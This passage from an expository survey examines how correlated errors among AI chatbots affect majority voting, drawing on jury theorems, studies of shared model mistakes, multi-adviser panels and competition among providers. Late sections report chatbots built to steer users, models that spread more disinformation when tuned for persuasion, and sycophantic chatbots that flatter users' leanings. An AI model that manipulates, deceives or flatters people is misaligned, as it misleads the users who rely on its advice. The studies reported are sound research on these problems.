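As the algorithm learns, the average voter improves but the majority gets slightly worse. The no-regret guarantee covers the expected loss of one voter who draws a source, not the majority vote of a million voters who draw from the same weights. Even with equal weights, the majority is right only 83% of the time, because the electorate has only three opinions to combine.

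In the local version of the scheme, people learn from successful predictors among their own contacts. This could keep more variety, and Spelda and colleagues argue that it also preserves conditional independence. Its advantage for the majority would depend on neighbourhoods following different predictors who do not make the same mistakes.

### Opinion leaders and the effective number of votes

The calculation with copiers belongs to a line of research on opinion leaders that predates chatbots. In 1989 Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong studied voters who copy an equally competent leader with some fixed probability and otherwise judge for themselves. Sven Berg extended the model to votes with unequal weights, and Goodin and Spiekermann extended it to leaders who are more or less competent than their followers. In *Courts of many minds* (2012), Spiekermann and Goodin used the idea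 to examine whether judges should interpret a constitution in line with popular opinion, which may follow a few leaders.

Other researchers describe the dependence between votes by correlation, without specifying its source. Krishna Ladha used the average correlation between pairs of voters, and Marcus Pivato used their average covariance. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) connects this approach to the opinion-leader model. It shows that if the voters and the leader are equally competent, the correlation between two votes is the square of the probability that a voter follows the leader. A 10% probability of following therefore produces a correlation of only 0.01. For voters who are right 60% of the time, the critical probability of 16.7% corresponds to a correlation of 0.028.

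If the leader's accuracy q differs from the voters', the correlation is

r = f²q(1 − q) / (m(1 − m)),

where m = fq + (1 − f)p is the average voter's accuracy after some have copied. The covariance, f²q(1 − q), does not depend on the voters' own competence or on their number. Adding voters to an electorate with one shared adviser therefore leaves the dependence between any two of them as strong as before.

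Karge also restates a theorem for more than two options, in which each voter may approve several. The theorem uses the margin d by which the average voter is more likely to approve the correct option than any other. A large electorate remains reliable under any leader, even one who is always wrong, if the share of voters who follow the leader stays below d/(1 + d). With two options and one vote each, d is 2p − 1 and the limit becomes 1 − 1/(2p), as before. In Karge's example, 100 voters with a margin of 0.3 choose among five options, and 10% of them follow a leader who is right half the time. The theorem guarantees only a 48% probability of a correct result. With 500 voters, the guarantee rises above 99%, because 10% is below the limit of 23%.

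Correlation also gives a simple estimate of how much information a large vote contains. If N votes have an average correlation of r, the variance of the share of correct votes is (1 + (N − 1)r)/N times the variance of a single vote. For M independent votes it would be 1/M times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r).

If the correlation between votes (r) is 0.1, then 101 votes are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and a million votes are equivalent to about 10. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however large the electorate. The same formula applies to panels of AI models that make similar mistakes.

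The effective number can make a majority look safer than it is. If 20% of a large electorate copies an adviser who is right 80% of the time, the formula gives 36 effective votes. A group of 37 independent voters with the same average accuracy of 64% would be right about 96% of the time, but the actual majority is right only 80% of the time. The formula accounts for how much the vote share varies but not for the pattern of that variation. Here the variation comes almost entirely from whether the adviser is right, and when the adviser is wrong, the share of correct votes falls below half.

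### Electorates that already share an opinion leader

All these losses are relative to an electorate whose voters would otherwise err independently, and few real electorates are like that. Suppose 30% of a large electorate already copies a television station that is right 70% of the time, while the rest judge for themselves and are each right 60% of the time. The majority is then right 70% of the time. If all the station's followers switch to a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 80% of the time too.

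The majority vote improves much more if only half of the station's followers switch to the chatbot. The station and the chatbot then have 15% of the voters each, too few for either one's errors to make the majority wrong. The majority fails only when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens 6% of the time, so the majority is right 94% of the time. But if the chatbot took its answers from the station's reporting, the two would tend to be wrong together. If the station were wrong every time the chatbot was, the majority would be right only 80% of the time, the same as if all the station's followers had switched.

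## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

A citizen who distrusts one company's chatbot can ask another's. When many voters do this, the majority becomes more reliable only if the models tend to be wrong on different questions. Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for reliance on one algorithm, or on several that behave alike. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop lets one disease wipe out the whole harvest.

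Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even in ordinary conditions. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants. Each can use its own recruiter's ranking or an algorithm's, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. They hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm hires the second applicant on a list whose errors may already have affected the first firm's choice. Its own recruiter might have spotted an excellent applicant whom the first firm missed.

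For example, suppose two firms each hire one of three applicants, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In a standard model of noisy rankings, recruiters put the best applicant first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other does. But if both use it, their hires are worth 12.36 in total on average, compared with 12.41 if both use recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions on the rankings, an algorithm with these effects exists for any level of human accuracy. The loss in this example is tiny, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market, concludes that the risk to overall welfare there does not seem grave.

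Voters do not compete for a scarce applicant, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but shared errors can still harm them. In the earlier example, where a television station and a chatbot each had 15% of the voters, the majority was wrong only when both sources were wrong. The same would be true if the two sources were chatbots from different companies. If each chatbot is right 80% of the time, the probability that both are wrong is 0.04 + 0.16r, where r is the correlation between their errors. This probability is 4% if they err independently, 10% if r is 0.4 and 13% if r is 0.56. If all these voters used the same chatbot, the probability of a wrong majority would be 20%.

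### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the three wrong options at random would have given 33%. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random.

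More accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers. On HELM, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy was associated with about 5 percentage points more agreement, compared with only 2 points for having the same developer. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

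The 33% baseline assumes that all three wrong options are equally likely to be chosen. If one draws 70% of the wrong answers and the others 15% each, two independent models will give the same answer on more than half of the questions they both get wrong. The measure is also of little use for yes-or-no votes, because two models that are both wrong always give the same answer. How often both models are wrong on the same question matters for those votes instead.

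### Wrong on the same questions

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures how far nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, make the same mistakes. In its test of whether one sentence follows from another, the majority view of 100 human annotators counted as correct. By the effective-number formula, the models' nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, while the votes of ten human annotators were equivalent to 5.8. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

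Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses to a prompt was better. The models matched the reference answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes.

Faulty reference answers could explain part of this, since models that answered correctly would all be marked wrong on those questions. If 4% of the reference answers were wrong and each model independently erred on 4% of the questions, the models' apparent errors would still correlate at about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random mistakes to the reference answers barely changed their estimate for ten weaker models, but those models make many more errors of their own.

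Adding five weaker models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to fail on different questions. But a majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test, about the safety of responses, the mixed group did better, 71% against 68%. Adding models that make different mistakes therefore helps only if it doesn't reduce accuracy too much.

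Two other studies from late 2026 tested smaller or openly available models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 models judge whether claims were true. The researchers read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 rough numerical estimates from different small models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones.

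Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 companies, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Their pairwise correlations had predicted about 2%. (Grading errors would look the same, so some of the 17 may not be real mistakes.)

Chen also proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine how often a whole group fails. For example, three models might each get two of four questions wrong, with each pair wrong together on exactly one, as independence would predict. If that question is the same for all three pairs, the majority is wrong on one of the four questions, but if it is different for each pair, the majority is wrong on three.

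The table compares models from the same company or family with models from different ones. The tasks differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Study | Models tested | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 15, including Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
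| Chen, harder questions | The same 15 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6, including Claude Opus 5 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 open models | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Choosing another company's model therefore restores some independence compared with using the same model, but little compared with using a different model from the same company. In the election above, lowering the correlation from 0.44 to 0.39 would reduce the chance of a wrong result by less than one percentage point.

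### Chance in forecasting errors

Forecasts raise a further problem because their errors partly reflect luck. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and it stayed about the same after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise".

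However, the 0.77 does not measure shared bias. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Two perfect forecasters of a fair coin would both give heads a 50% chance, so both would have an error of −0.5 after heads and +0.5 after tails. Their errors would have a correlation of 1, although neither forecaster is biased.

We can separate the two effects by writing each forecast as t + b, where t is the true probability and b is the forecaster's departure from it. If y is the outcome, the forecaster's error is b − (y − t), and y − t is the same for every forecaster. The covariance of two forecasters' errors is the covariance of their b's plus the average of t(1 − t), which comes from chance alone.

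Spiro's other figures show that chance cannot explain the whole correlation. The Metaculus crowd's average squared error was 0.084, and chance can account for at most that much, since the crowd's own mistakes would also contribute to its error. The variance of each model's errors was about 0.16. If the models had shared nothing but chance, their errors would have correlated at no more than 0.084/0.16, or about 0.52, which is lower than the observed correlation. The models must also have departed from the true probabilities in similar ways, perhaps because they lacked information that the crowd had. All three also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is more direct evidence of a common bias.

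*When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) similarly warns that correlations between the forecasts themselves partly reflect the assets and conditions that the systems are forecasting, as well as any similarity between the systems.

### Whether the errors have spread to human forecasters

Shared errors affect a vote only if people adopt them. Spiro looked for this on Metaculus, using 179 questions open before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20, but both could have been moving toward the truth as news came in. After Spiro allowed for movement toward the eventual outcome, the models' forecasts had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.36).

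This is weak evidence that the models had no influence. The test had only 23% power, so it would miss a real effect of the estimated size about three times in four. Spiro calculates that detecting such an effect reliably would take about 500 questions. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and the site's crowd forecast is a median, which may not move if only a minority of users copy the models.

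The timing is a bigger problem because the later forecasts were made about two months after ChatGPT's release. Few people were then in the habit of consulting it, and the three models that Spiro tested did not yet exist. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about citizens who use chatbots in 2026.

Spiro also found that, across five topics, the crowd's average errors resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT (r = 0.87) but not afterward (r = −0.28). Spiro suggests that the models inherited human biases from their training data. This is only a hypothesis, because with five topics neither correlation is statistically significant.

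### How much agreement is too much

Even where the right answers are known facts, models can be wrong on the same questions simply because some questions are harder for all of them. If two models are each right on 95% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, with equal numbers of both, each is right 75% of the time overall. Even if they err independently on each question, both are wrong on 10.25% of the questions, rather than the 6.25% expected from their overall accuracy, and their errors have a correlation of 0.21.

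Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. They estimated each question's difficulty with a statistical method from educational testing. After they accounted for difficulty, most of the excess agreement on HELM disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because the estimates of difficulty came from the same models. If every model gets the same questions wrong because of a shared weakness, those questions appear to be difficult. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this with 40 programs of one type, trained to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Analyzed alone, these programs appeared to make errors independently. When the researchers added programs of other types, which tended to make errors on different cases,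 the similarity among the original 40 became visible. The same happened with OpenAI's models on HELM. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect when almost all the available models share them.

Jo and colleagues also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They recommend that researchers decide in advance what agreement to treat as normal, include varied models and questions, and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines. In the Hugging Face data, they found two groups that matched the models' origins better than their strengths in particular subjects. They conclude that some monoculture exists there, but they cannot settle the question for HELM.

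Using an outside measure of difficulty avoids some of the circularity. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* used disagreement among human annotators and found that difficulty explains only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent models would have achieved, or 14% with a finer measure. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by the errors of weaker models. Adjusting for it left the correlation among leading models almost unchanged on one test and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Both results suggest that difficulty, at least as measured by human disagreement or weaker models' errors, is only a small part of the explanation.

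The jury theorem requires the models to be right more than half the time, even on hard questions. For a majority vote, whether they meet this requirement matters more than whether they err together because the questions are hard or because their training is similar.

### Possible causes

Researchers have proposed three main causes: common ancestry, similar tuning and shared data.

The evidence that common ancestry leads models to make the same mistakes is clearest among open models, which developers often build from one another. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a base architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on Hugging Face. On HELM, two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions they both missed. But ancestry cannot explain much of the correlation between leading companies' models.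 In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the correlation was highest between Claude and Gemini.

The main evidence that similar tuning leads models to make the same mistakes comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They simulated a market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, bet on which of two answers was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single copy (70.2%), and using 40 copies did not help. Across four different small models, the correlation was lower, at 0.40.

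Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference tuning, which trains a model to produce the kinds of responses that evaluators preferred. Tuning raised the correlation between repeated runs from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version of a model called Tulu 3, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. This is good evidence that tuning makes one model's answers more repeatable, but not that it makes different companies' models alike, because each comparison was between runs of the same model. The test questions also concern common misconceptions, so shared errors may be unusually frequent.

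Hossain and colleagues tuned three different small models by another method, and the average correlation fell from 0.17 to 0.15. But they trained each model for only 100 steps on about 200 examples, so the result does not rule out tuning as a cause either.

Shared training data is a plausible cause, since all the large models learn from much of the same public text, but it is the hardest cause to test. Begin and colleagues suggest that it explains the remaining correlation between different models. None of these studies tested whether otherwise identical models make different errors when trained on separate data. The studies also don't establish why more accurate models share more of their errors. One possibility is that good models no longer make the mistakes particular to each model, and mainly fail where the available evidence misleads them all.

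### Making models that err differently

People who assemble a group of AI advisers could choose models that are less alike. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compresses two models' responses together to measure how similarly the models construct text. Responses that share patterns take up less space when compressed together than separately. Among 38 models, pairs that differed more by this measure tended to share fewer wrong answers on each of ten tests, even after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups.

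Developers could also try to train models to fail on different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when one dataset can produce several accurate models that seldom all fail on the same case. Its theorems concern models that sort cases into two classes.

Models are least likely to make the same mistakes when they are trained on separate data. If each model learns from its own independent sample and has a 10% chance of being wrong about a given case, the chance that three models are all wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%. Dividing a fixed amount of data leaves less for each model, but Cohen and colleagues draw on an earlier result to show that, under certain conditions, two models trained on separate halves can both be wrong about the same case less often than a single model trained on all the data is wrong.

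Retraining on the same data with different random settings helps only if those settings cause the errors. Cohen and colleagues prove this for "pointwise replicable" learning methods, which usually give the same answer about a case when trained on different samples of data with the same random settings. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about the case, which must be below one half, and ρ the chance that two samples lead to different answers. With probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of sample, the chance that k retrained models are all wrong is at most (2q + √ρ)^k. If q is 5% and ρ is 1%, this chance is at most 0.8% for three models, for at least 90% of samples. However, such methods can require so much data that training each model on a separate sample is usually more efficient.

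Retraining models on the same data cannot supply evidence that the data lacks. If one person in 1,000 belongs to a certain group, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from it. Every model trained on that sample may then make the same mistake about the group. A sample of 5,000 reduces the chance to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, reducing the probability that all the models fail together to γ requires multiplying the amount of data by a factor proportional to ln(1/γ).

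Citizens who consult several chatbots can still miss information that was never published. If no published source mentions that a new bus line would shorten journeys from one neighborhood, models from different companies that learn only from published sources are all likely to leave it out.

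## Consulting several AI advisers and seeing them disagree

A citizen who asks several chatbots the same question sees how their answers divide, as well as which answer has the majority. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often such a panel will look divided even if every adviser is competent and independent. They count a panel as visibly split if at least two advisers are on each side, since a single dissenter may just be one adviser's slip. If K advisers are each right with probability p, and q = 1 − p, the probability of a visible split is

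1 − q^(K − 1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K − 1) × (Kq + p).

The two subtracted terms are the probability that at most one adviser is right and the probability that at most one is wrong.

As the panel grows, both a correct majority and a visible split become almost certain. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user still sees a split on about 61% of questions. A user who took a split as a sign that the advice had failed would nearly always be wrong.

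As more advisers are consulted, a visible split and a correct majority both approach certainty, at rates that depend on the advisers' accuracy. If each of K advisers is right with probability p and wrong with probability q, the probability of no visible split shrinks roughly like p^K, because nearly all the advisers have to be right. The probability of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))^K. The two rates are equal when p = 4q, or 80% accuracy. Below 80%, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority, first with 6 advisers at 60% accuracy, 14 at 70% and 32 at 75%. At 80% or above, this never happens. A panel can be both split and right, so the advice does not get worse when a split becomes the more likely outcome.

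The size of the majority matters, and it is reasonable to be less confident after a close result. With 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the split is 8 to 6. If the majority leads by d votes, it is right with probability 1/(1 + (q/p)^d), where p is the chance that each adviser is right and q is 1 − p. Opposing votes cancel out, so an 8 to 6 split is exactly as informative as two advisers who agree.

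Few citizens will ask 14 chatbots. Three independent advisers that are each right 80% of the time will disagree on 48% of questions. When they split 2 to 1, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single adviser, while a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time.

These figures assume that all the questions are equally difficult. If each adviser is right 51% of the time on half the questions and 89% of the time on the other half, the average is still 70%, but the majority of 14 is right only 76% of the time. Asking one chatbot the same question repeatedly has a similar limit. If each answer has only a 30% chance of being right, the answers split just as they would at 70%, so the user can't tell from the split that the majority is probably wrong.

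### Why unanimity can be weak evidence

Agreement is reassuring because independent advisers seldom all make the same mistake. If 14 independent advisers were each right 70% of the time, all of them would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. Sasahara and colleagues also simulated panels in which a common factor influenced every adviser. The whole panel was then wrong on about one question in 2,000 when the factor was weak and one in 66 when it was stronger. Even the stronger factor produces a correlation of about 0.32 between the advisers' errors, lower than most of the correlations measured between different companies' models. The stronger factor also made the panel look more united, reducing the share of questions with a visible split from 95% to 63%.

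Suppose three chatbots are each right 80% of the time. On 40% of questions they all repeat the same news report, which is also right 80% of the time, and otherwise they err independently. Their errors have a correlation of 0.4. When all three agree, they are right 88% of the time, compared with 98.5% if they always erred independently. When 14 such chatbots all agree, they are right only 81% of the time. Fourteen independent chatbots would all give the correct answer only 4% of the time, so when 14 agree, they are almost always repeating the report. Earlier researchers called this kind of result the "paradox of unanimity".

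Correlation between advisers' answers can make unanimous answers less reliable even when it makes majority answers more reliable. In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, all three advisers are right on 50% of questions, exactly two are right on 30%, and none is right on 20%. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, and the majority is right 80% of the time, compared with 78.4% for independent advisers. But when all three agree, they are wrong 29% of the time, compared with 7% for independent advisers.

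These results apply only to questions with a true answer. If chatbots disagree about the bus measure because they assume different aims, counting their recommendations shows which aims are more common among chatbots, but not which vote serves the tenant.

### How people respond to a panel

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how 348 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site used advice from several AI systems. Each person judged 50 cases in one of three tasks: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. Participants first gave their own answer, then read the AI predictions with short explanations and could change their answer.

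In the main study, 260 participants received advice from one, three or five AIs, each right in 70% of cases. Participants' first answers were right 64% of the time on average. In the income task, the final answers of people with three advisers were right in 73.7% of cases, compared with 70.6% for people with one. In the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. The reoffending task showed no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

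The table shows how often participants who had disagreed with the majority switched to its answer. The second column gives the accuracy the majority would have had if the AIs had erred independently. Their errors were probably not independent, because Tsuchiya and Baba trained them all on the same 500 cases.

| AI votes | Majority's accuracy under independence | Switched, income | Switched, reoffending | Switched, dating |
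|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 0 | 93% | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 70% | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

With five advisers, a single dissenter made participants significantly less likely to switch in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task. A 4 to 1 majority is as reliable as a 3 to 0 majority if the advisers err independently, yet participants followed it less often in all three tasks. This suggests people give a visible dissenter more weight than the vote count justifies, although the comparison is between different participants and cases.

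Dissent among the AIs made people less likely to follow bad advice, but also less likely to follow good advice. When three AIs were unanimously wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time in the income task, 42% in the reoffending task and 32% in the dating task. When one AI dissented from the wrong majority, these figures rose to 60%, 75% and 65%. But when one AI dissented from a correct majority, participants who had started with a wrong answer were less likely to switch to the right one. In the income task, the share who switched fell from 90% to 46%.

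Participants' answers still became more accurate in all three tasks when the AIs split 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. When the AIs split 3 to 2, accuracy did not improve significantly in any task, and confidence fell in the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion. Another possible reason is that the majority's advice was less useful in 3 to 2 splits, since the researchers did not assign the splits at random and the AIs probably disagreed more on difficult cases.

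In a second study, 88 more people saw three AIs with human names, faces and a conversational style. On average, this changed neither accuracy nor reliance on the AIs. None of the tasks was political, and unlike voters, participants had no stake in the answers.

### Advisers with aims of their own

The advisers discussed so far make honest mistakes, but a company may also design a chatbot to steer people. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies how much a single adviser of this kind can still help its user. The user wants to guess a set of yes-or-no facts correctly, while the adviser is designed to make the user guess "yes" as often as possible.

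Suppose residents think there is a 30% chance that a transit project will finish on time, and a contractor's chatbot is designed to persuade them that it will. The chatbot has accurate information about whether the project will be late. It says "on time" whenever that is true, and also in three sevenths of the cases where the project will be late. "On time" is then right half the time, which is just enough for residents to accept it. They are right in 70% of cases overall, the same as if they had ignored the chatbot and always guessed "late". Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the facts are independent of one another, the user gains nothing from the strategy that is best for the adviser. When the facts are related, the user can gain, but their number of correct guesses never rises by more than half.

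In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) ask whether competition between such advisers can do better. In their model, each provider has its own preferences about what the user does, and decides how its chatbot will respond in every possible conversation. The user knows these rules, talks to the chatbots and chooses an action. They analyze equilibria, in which no provider could benefit from changing its chatbot while the others stay the same.

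The central condition is that a weighted mix of the providers' aims comes close to the user's aims. Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the facts are y, and Uᵢ(a, y) the payoff of provider i, all between 0 and 1. There must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to one, and a constant c, such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state of the facts. No single provider needs to share the user's aims. For example, two providers might both care about the tenant's interests, but one gains an extra 0.2 from a yes vote and the other an extra 0.2 from a no vote. In the average of their payoffs, the extra amount is 0.1 for either vote. It therefore makes no difference to the choice, and ε is zero. Collina and colleagues give the similar case of medical chatbots from rival drug companies, each favoring its own drugs.

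If the condition holds and the user picks the single most useful chatbot, the user's expected payoff in every equilibrium is at most 2ε below what a chatbot with exactly the user's aims would provide. To see why, suppose ε is zero and the user gets less than that ideal chatbot would provide. Any provider could win the user by offering the ideal chatbot, and the result would be the same whichever provider did. The user's payoff would rise, and since it is a weighted average of the providers' payoffs plus a constant, at least one provider's payoff would rise too. That provider would gain by switching, so the original situation was not an equilibrium.

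A similar result holds for a user who consults all the chatbots, if an ideal chatbot could show the user which action is best. The result depends on competition, with each chatbot responding to what the others might reveal. In another example from Collina and colleagues, a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defense lawyer about a defendant who is guilty with probability two thirds. Their combined aims match the judge's exactly. But if each plans as though the other did not exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing and the defense lawyer makes half of the guilty defendants look like the innocent ones. The judge is then right two thirds of the time, no more often than by convicting everyone.

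### When competition fails

The condition fails when all the providers lean the same way. Suppose a ballot measure would tax data centers and every provider gained an extra 0.2 from a no vote. No mix of their aims would remove that leaning, and neither would adding more providers with the same interest. The smallest possible ε would be 0.1, so the theorem would limit the user's loss only to 0.2.

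If AI providers all try to serve the user but make random, independent errors, the average of enough providers comes close to the user's aims. For two actions and two possible states of the facts, the formula in Collina and colleagues' paper gives 254 providers as enough to bring that average within 0.1 (ε) of the user's aims with 95% probability. Fewer may be enough, but few citizens can choose among nearly that many separate companies, and companies that learn from similar data may make similar errors.

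Collina and colleagues tested the condition on survey answers from Americans and nine language models. Weighted mixes of the models' answers matched individual people better than the best single model did. Two other tests used 100 variations of a prompt as advisers, and the best mix reduced the average squared error by about 52% on moral judgments and 75% on film ratings. These results support the idea that a mix can be closer to a person than any single adviser in it, but the theorem limits the largest error, not the average one. A model's survey answers also don't show what its provider gains from a user's vote.

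*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users who differ from one another. Competition can protect each of them under a similar condition if providers can tailor a chatbot to each person, but it can fail completely if everyone must get the same one. Suppose one provider mildly wants tenants to vote with good information but cares more that shopkeepers stay uninformed and abstain, while its rival wants the reverse. Neither can inform one group without informing the other, so both may reveal nothing, and everyone abstains. Personalization would solve this problem, but Spelda and colleagues advise against it, and it makes it harder for outsiders to check what a chatbot tells people.

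The strongest assumption is that users know which chatbot serves them best. A doctor can compare treatments across many patients, but a voter seldom learns whether advice about a tax was good. If people choose the chatbot they find most appealing, competition may reward the wrong qualities. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write campaign messages that simulated voters preferred. The trained models beat their original versions in 52% to 55% of comparisons. The share of messages containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7% for one model and from 5.1% to 6.4% for the other, although both had instructions to stay truthful. The voters were themselves language models, and campaign messages are not advice, so this is only indirect evidence about chatbots that compete for users.

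Having several AI advisers to choose from protects citizens better against one company's leaning than against leanings, errors or gaps that the companies share. It protects only people who compare answers from different systems. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that someone could copy an AI many times to create an artificial majority.

Comparing advisers is most useful for facts that the citizen can check. If only one of five chatbots mentions that the tenant would save twenty minutes on the journey to work, the tenant can still look up the planned route. The tenant cannot check a forecast of traffic in five years this way, and has to rely on how many advisers give each answer and how independent they seem.

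## How people use AI advice, and what changes when they judge first

The calculations so far assumed simple rules for using advice, such as copying the adviser. In practice, people often tell a chatbot which way they are leaning before asking for its opinion, and chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they flatter users and agree with them. If a chatbot mainly confirmed people's first inclinations, a tenant who leaned toward the bus tax and a shopkeeper who leaned against it would end up further apart.

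Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with about 1,500 American adults. Each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included estimating a tax bill, sharing money with a stranger and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Participants first stated which way they were leaning. They then made their final choice either immediately or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

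The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet the conversations narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap without advice. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the gap would widen. The survey asked about sycophancy just before this prediction, which may have made the researchers more pessimistic.

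But when Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to support participants' leanings more strongly, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77% and the narrowing almost disappeared, though the gap did not widen. The researchers suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments the chatbot includes. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often. The ordinary version of the chatbot was about as sycophantic as 102 other models they tested.

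Conlon and Schwardmann warn that sycophancy may do more harm where people's identities are at stake, as in politics. Their policy question was hypothetical and not linked to any party.

### Learning and lost diversity

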